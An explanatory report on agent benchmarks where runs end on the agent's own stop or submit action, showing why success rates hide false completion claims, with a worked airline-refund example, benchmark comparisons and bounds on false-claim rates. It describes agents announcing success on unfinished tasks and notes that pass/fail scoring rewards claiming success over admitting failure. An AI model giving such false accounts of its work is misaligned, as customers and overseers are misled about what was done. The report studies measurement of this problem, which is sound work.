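# How agent benchmarks that end on the agent's own stop action hide false completion claims

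## How an agent's run ends and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing one action after another, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an airline's booking system. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for checking the results. Researchers run an agent on every task and usually publish one number, the share of attempts that passed the check. In many benchmarks, the agent ends the attempt itself by taking an action with a name like stop, submit, finish or done, and the check comes afterwards. An agent makes a false completion claim when it takes that action and announces success although the task is unfinished. The published number doesn't show how often this happens.

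### The parts of a run

An episode, or run, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the moment the attempt ends. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The model only produces output. The software around it, the harness, passes it observations, executes the actions it outputs, enforces limits and ends the run. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades them. Here "harness" covers both, because the distinction matters little for how runs end.

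A run can end because the agent takes a stop action, meaning any action by which it closes its own run. It can also end because it reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time, because of an error, or because the environment detects success and closes the run without waiting for the agent. The recorded cause is called the termination reason. In the robot benchmark *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a run ends when the agent declares completion, gives up, or uses up its turns or 30 minutes. Reaching the goal does not end the run, so the agent has to notice that it has finished.

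Runs have limits because an agent may otherwise wander in circles forever, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Gymnasium is a widely used software library for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its predecessor, Gym, had an early version of the problem this report describes. Gym sent a single signal, "done", at the end of every episode. According to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, that signal did not distinguish episodes that had reached a terminal state from those cut short by a time limit, and the developers later split it into two values, "terminated" and "truncated". The environment sent Gym's signal, whereas in benchmarks for language-model agents the agent often declares that it is done, and it can be wrong.

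The verifier is the check that decides whether the task was done. It may be a set of hidden tests for a coding task or a comparison of database states for a customer-service task. The verified success rate is the share of all runs that the verifier passes. A completion claim is the agent's own statement that the task is done, either in words or as a typed status such as "success". An agent may write that a flight is booked, but according to Anthropic's guide, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

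### One booking, four endings

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to move her from a Friday flight to a Thursday flight and refund the difference to her card. The Friday ticket cost $420 and the Thursday one costs $310, so the refund is $110. The agent can look up reservations, change flights and issue refunds. It can take up to 30 steps and has a stop action.

The airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) have much the same form. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has six tools that read the airline's database and six that change it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses these tasks, describes the score as a product of two conditions, so it is zero if either fails. The database must end in exactly the state that a set of reference actions produces on a fresh copy, and the agent must have told the customer every required fact.

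In the invented run, the agent finds the reservation, confirms the new fare with the customer, and changes the flight. It then calls the refund tool, and the run can continue in one of four ways.

- **Done and declared done.** The refund goes through. The agent writes that the customer is on the Thursday flight and that $110 is on its way to her card, and it stops.
- **False completion claim.** The refund tool returns an error. The agent sends the same message, word for word, and stops.
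- **Admitted failure.** The refund tool returns an error. The agent writes that it has changed the flight but could not issue the refund, and that a member of staff will have to do so. It stops.
- **Cut off.** The refund tool returns an error. The agent tries the call again with small variations until step 30, when the harness ends the run.

| Ending | Refund in the database | What the customer last hears about the refund | Termination reason | Score |
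|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done and declared done | yes | it is on its way | stop action | 1 |
| False completion claim | no | it is on its way | stop action | 0 |
| Admitted failure | no | the agent could not issue it | stop action | 0 |
| Cut off | no | nothing | step limit | 0 |

All three failed runs leave the database in the same state, with a Thursday flight and no refund. A verifier that compares databases correctly fails all three, since the customer did not get what she asked for, but it cannot tell them apart. The communication condition would not help either, because if the required fact is the refund amount, the agent that falsely announces a $110 refund has met it.

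Benchmarks can score different kinds of failure the same way. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated household robots for which the benchmark records the same failure whether the agent never finishes the task, finishes but doesn't stop, or reports success without sufficient evidence. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a coding agent gets the same failing result whether it quits as soon as something goes wrong or keeps working until its budget is gone, although it stopped too early in one case and too late in the other.

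False completion claims are common among failed runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs from τ²-Bench by their closing messages. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed to have completed an action, which Advani calls "false success". In another 753 (44%), it made no such claim. Advani calls these "honest failure", though they include runs where the agent closed by asking whether to proceed as well as runs where it admitted failure. The remaining 361 did not clearly fit either category. These shares are approximate because Advani sorted the runs with text patterns, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, 279 runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete, but only 41 of these had succeeded. Another 201 runs ran out of budget.

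A run that is cut off may still have completed the task. If the refund had gone through at step 30, the database would be correct, but the agent would have said nothing about it. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found four such runs when they tested Claude Opus 5 on *CodeActionBench*, a benchmark of robot manipulation. In each, the robot had done the task, but a limit ended the run before the agent reported anything. They record the claim as missing, which is more accurate than counting it as wrong.

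### The two jobs of a stop action

A stop action signals the harness to end the run. Benchmarks often use the same call to report to the user that the work is finished, but the report isn't necessary, and a stop action without a message only ends the run. In the booking example, the agent that falsely claims completion and the agent that admits failure take the same stop action but send different messages.

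Lyu and colleagues give their agents a call named "done" with two fields, a written report and a yes-or-no claim of success. They instruct agents to use it when the task is complete or when they cannot proceed, so the call alone shows only that the agent has stopped. The yes-or-no field records whether the agent claims to have succeeded. When an agent answers yes in that field on a failed run, they call this false completion claim an "overclaim".

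The name of a stop action can mislead a reader of the logs. In the basic setup that Chen, Zhao and colleagues use for coding agents, an agent submits its result by calling "task_complete", and it is supposed to set the field "verified" to false if it could not test its work. Anyone who counted every call to "task_complete" as a completion claim would include agents that had properly disclosed this problem. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, the agent usually ends a run with a COMMIT that submits its conclusion, for example which of 32 samples is contaminated. The submission does not include how sure the agent is, and whoever analyses the runs has to decide whether to treat it as a completion claim.

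Only the second job affects the user, because she sees the claim but has no access to the verifier. Barres and colleagues note that in benchmarks where only the agent has tools, the user can perceive the agent's actions only through communication. A real customer is in nearly the same position until her card statement arrives. If the agent admits failure, she knows that she must ask someone else for the $110. If the harness cuts the agent off, she can see that her request is still open. If the agent falsely claims to have finished, she does not get the refund and has good reason not to pursue it. Advani describes the same problem in deployed systems, where the customer believes the problem is fixed, the refund is never issued, and nobody notices until the damage has accumulated.

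Users who can check the result themselves may be better protected. In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer has a phone and can see whether its data connection works. Advani counted false completion claims in 3% of failures in those tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks. He does not claim that the checking caused the difference. Only one domain allows such checking, with 15 cases, and it differs from the airline tasks in other ways.

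### False claims and lies

A completion claim is false if the agent says it did the task and the task was not done. The claim is a lie only if the agent also believed it to be false. The booking agent may have misread the error as a confirmation, lost track of the refund during a long conversation, or produced the closing message that usually follows a flight change. It may also have recognized the error and announced the refund anyway. In every case the customer is in the same position, and a benchmark would need to record the same two facts, what the agent claimed and whether the task was done.

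Chen, Fang and colleagues say their labels record only whether the agent achieved the required state, whether it issued a judgement, and whether the two matched. The labels do not identify an internal cause for each failure. Advani offers some evidence about causes for one model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false claims he found arguments for why the requested action should have worked, instead of a check that it had. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, though the evidence comes from one model on one benchmark.

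Sometimes an agent's claim of success reflects no judgement about the outcome. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, has agents write a status of success or failure when they finish. Advani found that two of the four agent designs he examined always wrote "success", whatever the outcome, and he left them out of his count.

The verifier can also be wrong, which makes the measured rate of false completion claims less accurate. In practice, a claim counts as false when the verifier rejects it, and this will include some claims that should have been accepted. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a τ²-Bench task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but was scored as a failure. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks offers a cleaned subset and lists faults,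 including tasks that refer to past dates, which makes the requested actions impossible.

### Who decides that the run is over

Three designs give different answers to this question. In the design described so far, the agent ends the run.

A benchmark can instead give each run a fixed budget of steps, tokens or hours, which the run uses in full because the agent cannot end it early. The booking agent would then run for all 30 steps. It could still tell the customer that the refund was on its way, but that message would not end the run, and the agent would have steps left to discover the error.

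In the remaining design, something other than the agent checks that the task is complete before the run can end. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) has the agent submit a certificate, a structured statement of what it has done and the evidence for it. A deterministic program compares the certificate with the task's requirements and with a record of evidence that the agent cannot alter. If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with the reasons, and the agent keeps working. *Bounded Loops* (2026) also leaves the decision to a check that the working agent cannot modify, and adds that somebody must still measure how often the check accepts unfinished work. In the booking example, such a check would find no refund and return the task to the agent. The customer would still receive the false message if the agent wrote to her before asking to stop.

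In most benchmarks for language-model agents, the agent ends its own run and a check follows. The result counts toward the score, but the agent never receives it. Benchmarks for simulated robots are more divided. Of ten earlier ones that Chen, Fang and colleagues compare, four let the agent end the run and six leave that to the evaluator.

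## What stop and submit actions record in existing benchmarks

Researchers in robot navigation adopted the stop action in 2017 and 2018 with the stated aim of testing whether an agent that had reached its goal recognized that it had. Benchmarks for household robots, command lines, phone apps and customer service now have their own ways for an agent to end a run, but they differ in what that action means and whether it affects the score.

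### The "done" action in robot navigation

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presented Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. The agent can turn left or right, look up or down, move forward, or stop, and the stop action ends the run. A run succeeds if the agent ends less than 3 metres from the goal along the walkable route. Every run starts at least 5 metres from the goal, so an agent cannot succeed by standing still.

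The paper describes stopping as a fundamental part of the task, because it demonstrates understanding and frees the agent to do something else at the goal. Other recent navigation work did not train agents to stop, so Anderson, Wu and colleagues also reported success under an "oracle" stopping rule to separate finding the goal from recognizing it. This rule treats the agent as if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal.

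In 2018, some navigation benchmarks ended a run and counted it as a success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the report of a working group on navigation research, advised against this because the agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal". It recommended a special stop action, with the suggested name DONE, and said that researchers should judge the agent's position when it produces this action, even if it was closer to the goal earlier in the run. A run without a DONE counts as a failure, however close the agent came.

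The group also proposed a summary measure, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S_i \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs, taking a path twice as long as necessary each time, scores 0.25. A failed run adds nothing to the sum, so an agent that produces DONE in the wrong room scores zero for that run, the same as one that never produces DONE.

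The paper suggests several additional measures, including the distance to the goal at the end of the run, the number of collisions and the energy spent. It does not suggest measuring how often agents produce DONE in the wrong place. The group introduced the action as a sign of understanding, but used it only to make success harder.

The stop action is an imperfect test of whether an agent recognizes its goal. One Room-to-Room baseline turned to a random heading, moved forward five times and stopped. It succeeded in 13.2% of test runs with no means of recognizing a goal. A single correct stop may therefore be luck, though a high success rate is evidence that an agent recognizes its goals.

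### What oracle success measures

Oracle success became a standard measure in the field. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines the oracle success rate (OSR) as the share of runs in which the agent was within the success radius at any step:

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\min_t \lVert p_t - p_g\rVert \le d_{\text{th}}\right)$$

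In this formula $p_t$ is the agent's position at step $t$, $p_g$ is the goal, and $d_{\text{th}}$ is the radius, typically 3 metres. The ordinary success rate applies the same test to the place where the agent stops. It can't exceed the oracle rate, and the difference between them is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal area and ended up somewhere else. The results for Room-to-Room show how large this difference was at the start:

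| Who navigated | Success | Oracle success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, buildings used in training | 38.6% | 52.9% | 14.3 points |
| Trained agent, new buildings (test set) | 20.4% | 26.6% | 6.2 points |
| Random agent, test set | 13.2% | 18.3% | 5.1 points |
| People, test set | 86.4% | 90.2% | 3.8 points |

On the test set, the trained agent came within 3 metres of the goal in 26.6% of runs, but almost a quarter of those runs ended outside that range. For people, the share was about one in 24. The problem persisted as agents improved. *Learning to Stop* (2020), a study of street navigation, found that an agent on the right path had about a 30% chance of stopping at the right position. In one of its examples, the instructions put the goal slightly past a parking pay station, but the baseline agent stopped as soon as it recognized the pay station. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao,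 Qi and Wu, 2023) found differences of up to 9% between success and oracle success for four leading methods.

More recent agents still make this mistake. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) tested agents that had no special training for navigation. In one run, the agent followed its route through a bedroom, a small red room and a stair hall, and passed within 3 metres of the goal. It then crossed the hall to the doorway of another red room and stopped 3.62 metres from the goal. The paper attributes five of 18 failures to the decision to stop. In all five, the agent had at least 380 moves left, so a shortage of moves can't explain them.

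Oracle success is a poor guide to false completion claims. Comparing it with the success rate identifies agents that reached the goal but did not stay there. An agent that never comes near the goal, but mistakes the wrong room for it and stops, scores zero on both measures. In the Room-to-Room test results, 73.4% of the trained agent's runs never came within 3 metres of the goal. These runs make up most of the failures, and neither rate, nor the difference between them, shows how many ended in a mistaken stop.

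### Rules in seven benchmarks

Outside navigation, benchmark designers had to decide what a stop action should mean when the goal is to change the environment rather than reach a place. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives simulated household robots instructions such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. The agent has 13 actions: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects, and Stop. It has no action for giving up. The harness ends any run that exceeds 1,000 steps or causes more than 10 failed actions, such as bumping into a wall or trying to pick up a countertop.

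The verifier then checks the objects against the task's goal conditions. Putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. Shridhar and colleagues report both the share of runs that meet every condition and the average share of conditions met. A robot that puts an unheated slice on the counter gets 50% partial credit, whether it then chooses Stop or walks into walls until the harness ends the run.

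A user's modified copy of the evaluation script, *eval_task.py* on Hugging Face, executes actions in a loop and leaves the loop when it reaches the maximum number of steps or failed actions. This copy replays expert actions instead of running a model, so its editor has disabled the lines that handle the stop action, which would only print a message and leave the loop. After the loop, the script checks whether the goal conditions hold, regardless of how the loop ended. It then saves the task, the number of conditions met, the scores and the reward. It doesn't save the stop action or the termination reason, so nobody can tell from the record which failed robots had declared themselves finished. The ALFRED leaderboard also scores behaviour alone, by replaying the action sequences that researchers submit.

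Secondary accounts of when a run ends can be unreliable. *OPEx* (2024) describes ALFRED runs as ending when the agent meets the goal conditions or runs out of steps, and does not mention the stop action. Under that rule, an agent could not stop too early. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) agrees with the original paper that a full-task run ends at a stop action, a step limit or too many errors. It adds that in a separate test of single subgoals, the run also ends when the agent succeeds. ALFRED's ending rule therefore depends on the test, so a reader needs to know which test produced a score.

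*EmbodiedBench* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, ends a run when the model returns an empty plan. A run also ends when the robot completes the task, when it exceeds a limit of 15 to 30 steps depending on the task, or when the model produces more than 10 invalid actions. The paper explains that the model returns an empty plan because it wrongly assumes the task is complete, and that it tends to keep returning empty plans after the first. The harness stops at the first one to save computation.

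Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, such as compiling code or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), its reference agent, Terminus 2, has the model reply with four fields: analysis, plan, commands and "task complete". A test suite checks whether the model did the task. The result is usually a single percentage. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) ran Terminus 2 with GPT-5.5 on 36 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and reports that it solved 21, or 58.33%. That percentage does not show how many of the 15 unsolved tasks the model had marked "task complete".

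The public data from AppWorld and τ²-Bench are enough to recover what agents claimed. An AppWorld agent finishes with a call that writes its status to a simulated supervisor's database, and the benchmark's developers have released their experiment records. The τ²-Bench leaderboard includes whole conversations along with their scores. Advani counted false completion claims in these two collections.

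Chen, Fang and colleagues designed their household benchmark, VIGIL, around the agent's final claim. The agent must end each run with a report containing one of eight statuses, including "success", "fail", "on" and "off". They point out that some tasks make no sense if the agent only stops without reporting anything. If the task is to find out whether a lamp is on, the agent can stop at the right time and still have the wrong answer.

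| Benchmark | How the agent closes a run | Can it report failure? | What decides a pass | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | stop action | no | final position within 3 metres of the goal | success, oracle success, distance from the goal, path length |
| ALFRED | Stop action | no | state of the objects at the end | task success, share of goal conditions met |
| EmbodiedBench | empty plan | no | completion of the task, which ends the run | success rates |
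| Terminal-Bench with Terminus 2 | "task complete" field | only in free text | test suite | share of tasks solved |
| AppWorld | call with a status | yes, with the status "fail" | tests of the apps' data | score for each task, records of runs |
| τ²-Bench | closing message | yes, in words | database state and required facts | score for each run, full conversations |
| VIGIL | report with a status | yes, with the status "fail" | state of the world and a matching report | completion with and without the report |

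### Runs that reach the limit

Benchmark designers also have to decide how to score an agent that has done the task but has not declared it finished when the budget runs out. Under the navigation group's rule, such a run fails. In ALFRED it passes, because task success depends only on the state of the objects at the end. Chen, Fang and colleagues record the run as completed in the simulated world but not as a benchmark success. This case cannot occur in EmbodiedBench if completing the task automatically ends the run.

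Each rule affects what an agent gains by stopping. If a run without a stop action always fails and a wrong stop carries no extra penalty, an agent that is unsure whether it has arrived should stop before the limit, because it might be right. An observer who reads such a guess as a confident claim misunderstands it. Under ALFRED's rule the agent has less reason to guess, since it can leave the world as it is and let the harness end the run.

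Some benchmarks score the path an agent takes instead of how the run ends. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong et al., 2024) tests agents on live websites and marks the steps that every successful route must include, which it calls key nodes. If the task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on a review site, the key nodes are opening the right page, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity, with the last two in either order. The score depends only on the key nodes, and a run succeeds if it reaches all of them. This is a reasonable choice for live websites, because a benchmark cannot reset them and compare their final state with a reference. But it is close to oracle success, because the agent gets credit for having been in the right places and does not have to recognize that it has finished.

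The scoring rule for AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, is harder to establish. *AndroidWorld* (2024) describes 116 tasks in 20 real apps, each with its own code that checks the device's state for success. *Building a Stable Planner* (2025) adds that each task has a strict step limit. With such a check, the harness could credit every run that leaves the phone in the right state, or only those that the agent also declared finished. If the agent saves a new contact on its last permitted step and the harness then ends the run, the run passes under the first rule but fails under the second.

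If the harness credits only runs that the agent declares complete, some of the failures are tasks that the agent completed, and they should not be counted as unfinished work. The description of the success check does not settle whether the harness does this, so researchers would need to look in the evaluation code. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) sets a useful example by naming the exact version of the official AndroidWorld evaluator that produced its scores.

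That paper also shows the extra work needed to find early stops among failures. It sorted the failures of a single-agent baseline by cause and labelled five as "premature completion", 31 as errors of perception, and 20 as loops in which the agent repeated the same failing action. There were probably more than five false completion claims, because each failure appears under only one cause. A run in which the agent misread the screen and then announced success could be among the errors of perception. The paper also counts nine failures in which the agent wrongly believed that text had reached a form, and it might well have gone on to report that the form was complete.

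The same choice arises in coding benchmarks when a patch is unfinished. The agent edits a software project's files over many steps, and hidden tests check whether the result works. If the budget runs out before the agent finishes, the harness can discard the edits or submit them as they stand. Automatic submission tests the code more fairly, because a working fix counts even if the agent never declared it finished. But the agent did not choose to submit. The harness might submit a patch while the agent is halfway through a repair, with a failing test on its screen. If the log records only "submitted", this run looks the same as one in which the agent announced a finished repair. Counting every rejected submission as a false completion claim would include this run, even though the agent made no such claim and had good reason not to.

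### When a stop amounts to a claim

A stop action can therefore mean that the agent thinks it has succeeded, that it has given up, that it is guessing, or that the harness acted for it. An observer can read it as a completion claim if three conditions hold:

- The agent had another way to end the run, such as declaring failure.
- The agent, and not the harness, wrote the status.
- The instructions described the action to the agent as meaning that the task is done.

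Agents need a separate action for giving up. In the booking example, a support agent with only a "finish" action must use it both when it has issued the refund and when it has found that it can't. Room-to-Room and ALFRED also give their agents a single stop action for both cases. Terminus 2 is similar, since it has no field for giving up. The model can explain the problem in its analysis, but it must then either set "task complete" or keep working until something else ends the run. RUIBench, the robot benchmark described earlier, lets the agent either give up or declare completion, so its choice shows whether it claims to have completed the task.

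*Embodied Agents Take Control* offers direct evidence that agents stop without claiming success. It records whether the agent chose to stop and, separately, whether the agent believed at the end that it had arrived, might have arrived, or had not arrived. In at least five of the 18 failures, the agent chose to stop while hedging about its arrival, which the paper labels a "gamble". In another, the agent claimed to have arrived while standing on a hearth rug across the room from the archway it had named. Counting stops alone would group all six runs together, although only the last is a clear false completion claim.

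Automatic submission violates the condition that the agent wrote the status, and other designs violate it less obviously. In *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), a test in which a simulated robot must move through a building to answer a question, a run can end when the agent chooses Done, when it has used its step budget, or when a detector finds that it has not moved for eight steps. The agent chooses only the first ending. The benchmark records the robot's answer separately, and a parsed answer does not show that the robot claims to have reached the object in question. In EmbodiedBench, the agent ends the run by returning an empty plan, but the designers interpret that plan as a claim of completion. A model that does not know what to do next could also return an empty plan. The designers' interpretation may be right in most cases, but the run contains no statement that anyone could check.

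A status must also be able to vary. Some AppWorld agents write "success" after every run, so their status formally meets the condition but gives no information about what happened.

The description of a stop action matters because the name alone may not show what the action means. The navigation group chose DONE to show that the agent understands it has reached the goal, but defined it as a signal that the agent is "ready to be evaluated", which is also true of an agent that has given up. One of the test scenarios in the same paper calls the action "Terminate", which suggests even less about success. The early navigation and household agents didn't receive a description of the action. Anderson, Wu and colleagues trained theirs to copy the next move along the shortest route to the goal, and Shridhar and colleagues trained theirs to imitate expert demonstrations. When these agents stop, they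 are predicting that an expert would stop there, which may be wrong but isn't a statement to a user.

Language-model agents learn what an action means from their instructions, so small changes in wording can change what a stop shows. In CodeActionBench, agents call "done" whether they have finished or are stuck, so only the yes-or-no field shows whether they claim to have finished. If a benchmark told agents to call "done" only on success, the call itself would be a stronger signal, but an agent that had failed would have no honest way to stop.

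VIGIL is the only benchmark in the table whose closing action meets all three conditions by design. AppWorld's status meets them if the agent sometimes writes "fail". Advani excluded 3,120 AppWorld runs in which the agent stopped partway without writing a status, and these runs contain no claim. In τ²-Bench, the agent can admit failure in words or transfer the customer to a human, so the claim is in the closing message rather than in the fact that the run ended.

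The "task complete" field in Terminal-Bench is clearly named and filled in by the model, but it is weaker evidence of a completion claim because the model has no matching option to report failure. A careful reader would also check the accompanying analysis. A stop in Room-to-Room or ALFRED shows that the agent ended the run, and an empty plan in EmbodiedBench shows that the model proposed no further action. Counting either as a false completion claim would require evidence about the agent's judgement that these benchmarks did not collect.

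## Why a success rate cannot reveal false completion claims

Even if a benchmark meets every condition in the last section, readers who have only its verified success rate can work out limits on how often agents falsely claimed success, but not the exact figure. If they also know the share of runs in which the agent claimed completion, they can usually narrow those limits, and in some benchmarks they can calculate the figure exactly.

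### Limits on the share of false claims

Let $s$ be the verified success rate, $c$ the share of runs with a completion claim, and $f$ the share of runs with a completion claim that the verifier rejects. Let $a$ be the share of runs that passed and had a claim. All four are shares of all runs, and they fit together like this:

| | Completion claim | No claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | $a$ | $s - a$ | $s$ |
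| Failed | $f$ | $1 - s - f$ | $1 - s$ |
| Total | $c$ | $1 - c$ | 1 |

A reader who knows only $s$ knows only the last column. A false completion claim requires a failed run, so $f$ cannot exceed the share of runs that failed. It can be as low as zero, because the agent may have admitted every failure or run out of steps:

$$0 \le f \le 1 - s$$

With a success rate of 60%, anything from 0 to 40% of runs may contain a false completion claim.

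Now add the claim rate. Every claim belongs to a run that passed or a run that failed, so $c = a + f$. The passed runs can account for at most $s$ of the claims. If there are more claims than passes, the surplus must belong to failed runs, which gives $f \ge c - s$. There also can't be more false claims than claims, or more than failures. Together:

$$\max(0,\ c - s) \le f \le \min(c,\ 1 - s)$$

If $s$ = 60% and $c$ = 90%, then $f$ lies between 30% and 40%. Of 100 runs, 40 failed and 10 had no completion claim. If those 10 runs all failed, the other 30 failed runs had false claims, and $f$ is 30%. If those 10 runs all passed, all 40 failed runs had false claims, and $f$ is 40%.

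The claim rate does not always help this much. The gap between the two limits equals the smallest of $s$, $1-s$, $c$ and $1-c$. If half the runs passed and the agent claimed success in half, $f$ could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, the same range the success rate gives alone. The claim rate is most useful when agents claim success in nearly every run or in hardly any.

In one case it settles the matter. If a run can pass only with a completion claim, then every pass has one, $a$ equals $s$, and

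$$f = c - s$$

If a pass also requires a matching report, the same 60% success rate and 90% rate of completion claims mean that exactly 30% of runs end in a false claim. VIGIL, the household benchmark, has this requirement, so for tasks that change the environment, the share of false completion claims is the share of runs that end with the status "success" minus the success rate. Chen, Fang and colleagues also publish a rate that ignores the report, but it can only set limits on the share of false claims.

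Of the 9,876 customer-service runs that Advani sorted, 8,146 (82.5%) passed, so the success rate shows only that the share with a false completion claim is at most 17.5%. If his labels are correct, the share is between 6.2% and 9.9%, depending on how many of the unclear closing messages were claims. The failure rate is also a poor predictor of how often agents make false claims. Agents failed about twice as often in the airline tasks as in the telecom tasks, but they made false completion claims more than 25 times as often.

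### Why the stop rate is no substitute

Many benchmarks log the stop action but not what the agent claimed, so it is tempting to use the share of runs that the agent ended itself in place of $c$. Call this stop rate $d$. If agents also stop to admit failure, and do so in a share $q$ of runs, then $d = c + q$, provided that every claim comes with a stop. Subtracting the success rate gives

$$d - s = (c - s) + q$$

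which is too high by the share of admissions. Consider an agent that passes 60 of 100 runs and says so each time, falsely claims success in 10, and admits failure in 30. It stops in all 100. Someone who treated stops as claims would conclude that 40% of runs contained a false completion claim, four times the true figure, and would have counted every admission as an offence.

Advani examined 1,879 failed AppWorld runs that had a status. The status was "success" in 1,425 of them and "fail" in 454, so counting every status call as a claim of completion would overstate the number of false completion claims by about a third.

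Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran browser agents on ordinary websites and on versions with an obstacle added, such as a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. Of the runs on altered sites that agents ended with their completion action, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. The researchers call it a "belief failure" when an agent takes this action although a required change is missing, but they add that the agent "need not claim success". Each agent's percentage is therefore an upper limit on the share of these runs that ended in a false completion claim.

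The stop rate can also be too low, because an agent can make a false completion claim without stopping. The booking agent might falsely tell the customer that her refund is on its way, then look up something else and reach step 30. When such runs are possible, the stop rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the claim rate.

### Two releases of one agent

Suppose the airline's supplier tests two releases of its support agent on the same 100 booking tasks. The first is the agent from the example above, and the second never reports failure. Both claim success in every run that passes.

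| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and claimed | 60 | 65 |
| False completion claims | 10 | 35 |
| Admitted failures | 30 | 0 |
| Published success rate | 60% | 65% |
| Chance that "done" is true | 60 of 70, or 86% | 65 of 100, or 65% |
| Share of failures claimed as successes | 10 of 40, or 25% | 35 of 35, or 100% |

The published score rises by 5 points, while false completion claims rise from 10 to 35. A reader who applied the limits to the published scores might even expect an improvement, because the upper limit on $f$ falls from 40% to 35%.

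The last two rows of the table have different denominators, so one rate cannot stand in for the other. A customer who hears "done" needs to know how often that is true. A developer studying how the agent behaves when it fails needs the share of failures that it claims as successes. Bai and colleagues report both rates for their robot agents, along with the claim rate.

Release 2 completes five more bookings than release 1, but whether it is the better product depends on how much harm a false completion claim does. Let a completed task be worth 1 to the airline, an admitted failure 0, and a false completion claim $-L$. Release 1 is then worth $60 - 10L$ and release 2 is worth $65 - 35L$, and the two are equal at $L = 0.2$. Release 2 is better only if the harm from a false claim is less than a fifth of the value of a completed task, which seems unlikely for refunds. Release 1 leaves staff with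 30 cases that they know are open, while release 2 leaves 35 customers waiting for something that will not happen, and the airline would have to check all 100 cases to find them.

The numbers above are invented, but question-answering models have produced a similar pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher, but GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

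### What a pass/fail score rewards

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between releases, and they can use the same verifiers to supply the reward in training. Either way, it matters what an agent gains by admitting failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the task is in fact complete when the agent ends its run. The expected score then depends on what a pass requires:

| What earns a pass | Agent claims success | Agent admits failure |
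|---|---|---|
| Correct final state | $p$ | $p$ |
| Correct final state and a completion claim | $p$ | 0 |
| The same, but the verifier passes unfinished work with probability $e$ | $p + (1-p)e$ | 0 |

In the first row, the closing message does not affect the score. The booking agent whose refund call returned an error has $p = 0$ and scores zero whatever it tells the customer. A developer who selects the release with the higher score therefore has no reason to prefer one that reports the failure truthfully. Training on this score also does not teach the model to admit failure, so what it says depends on its other training.

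In the second row, an agent that admits failure loses whatever chance it had of scoring. Kalai and colleagues analyse this situation for question answering, where "I don't know" scores 0. They prove that a model that maximises its expected score never abstains, because at least one available answer has some chance of scoring 1. For the same reason, an agent with a 5% chance of having finished gets a higher expected score by claiming success.

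The third row concerns an agent that knows it has failed. If the verifier is perfect, the agent gains nothing by claiming completion. If the verifier sometimes passes unfinished work, the claim is worth $e$, while admitting failure is still worth nothing. The claim has this advantage only if the verifier treats the two messages differently. If it compares databases and ignores what the agent wrote, its mistakes benefit both messages equally, as in the first row. If a language model does the grading and reads the message, the claim may raise $e$. The judges that Advani tested leaned towards "completed" when the closing language was confident, whatever the outcome.

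An admission does not score higher in any of the three rows, and scoring of this kind is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that prominent leaderboards use and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, the grading instructions may place "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. In SWE-bench, one of the other nine, agents fix reported bugs in software projects, and a wrong patch scores the same as a statement that the agent is unsure. Recording the agent's claim changes this only if the ranking uses it. Lyu and colleagues record what each robot agent claims in CodeActionBench but rank the agents by success alone.

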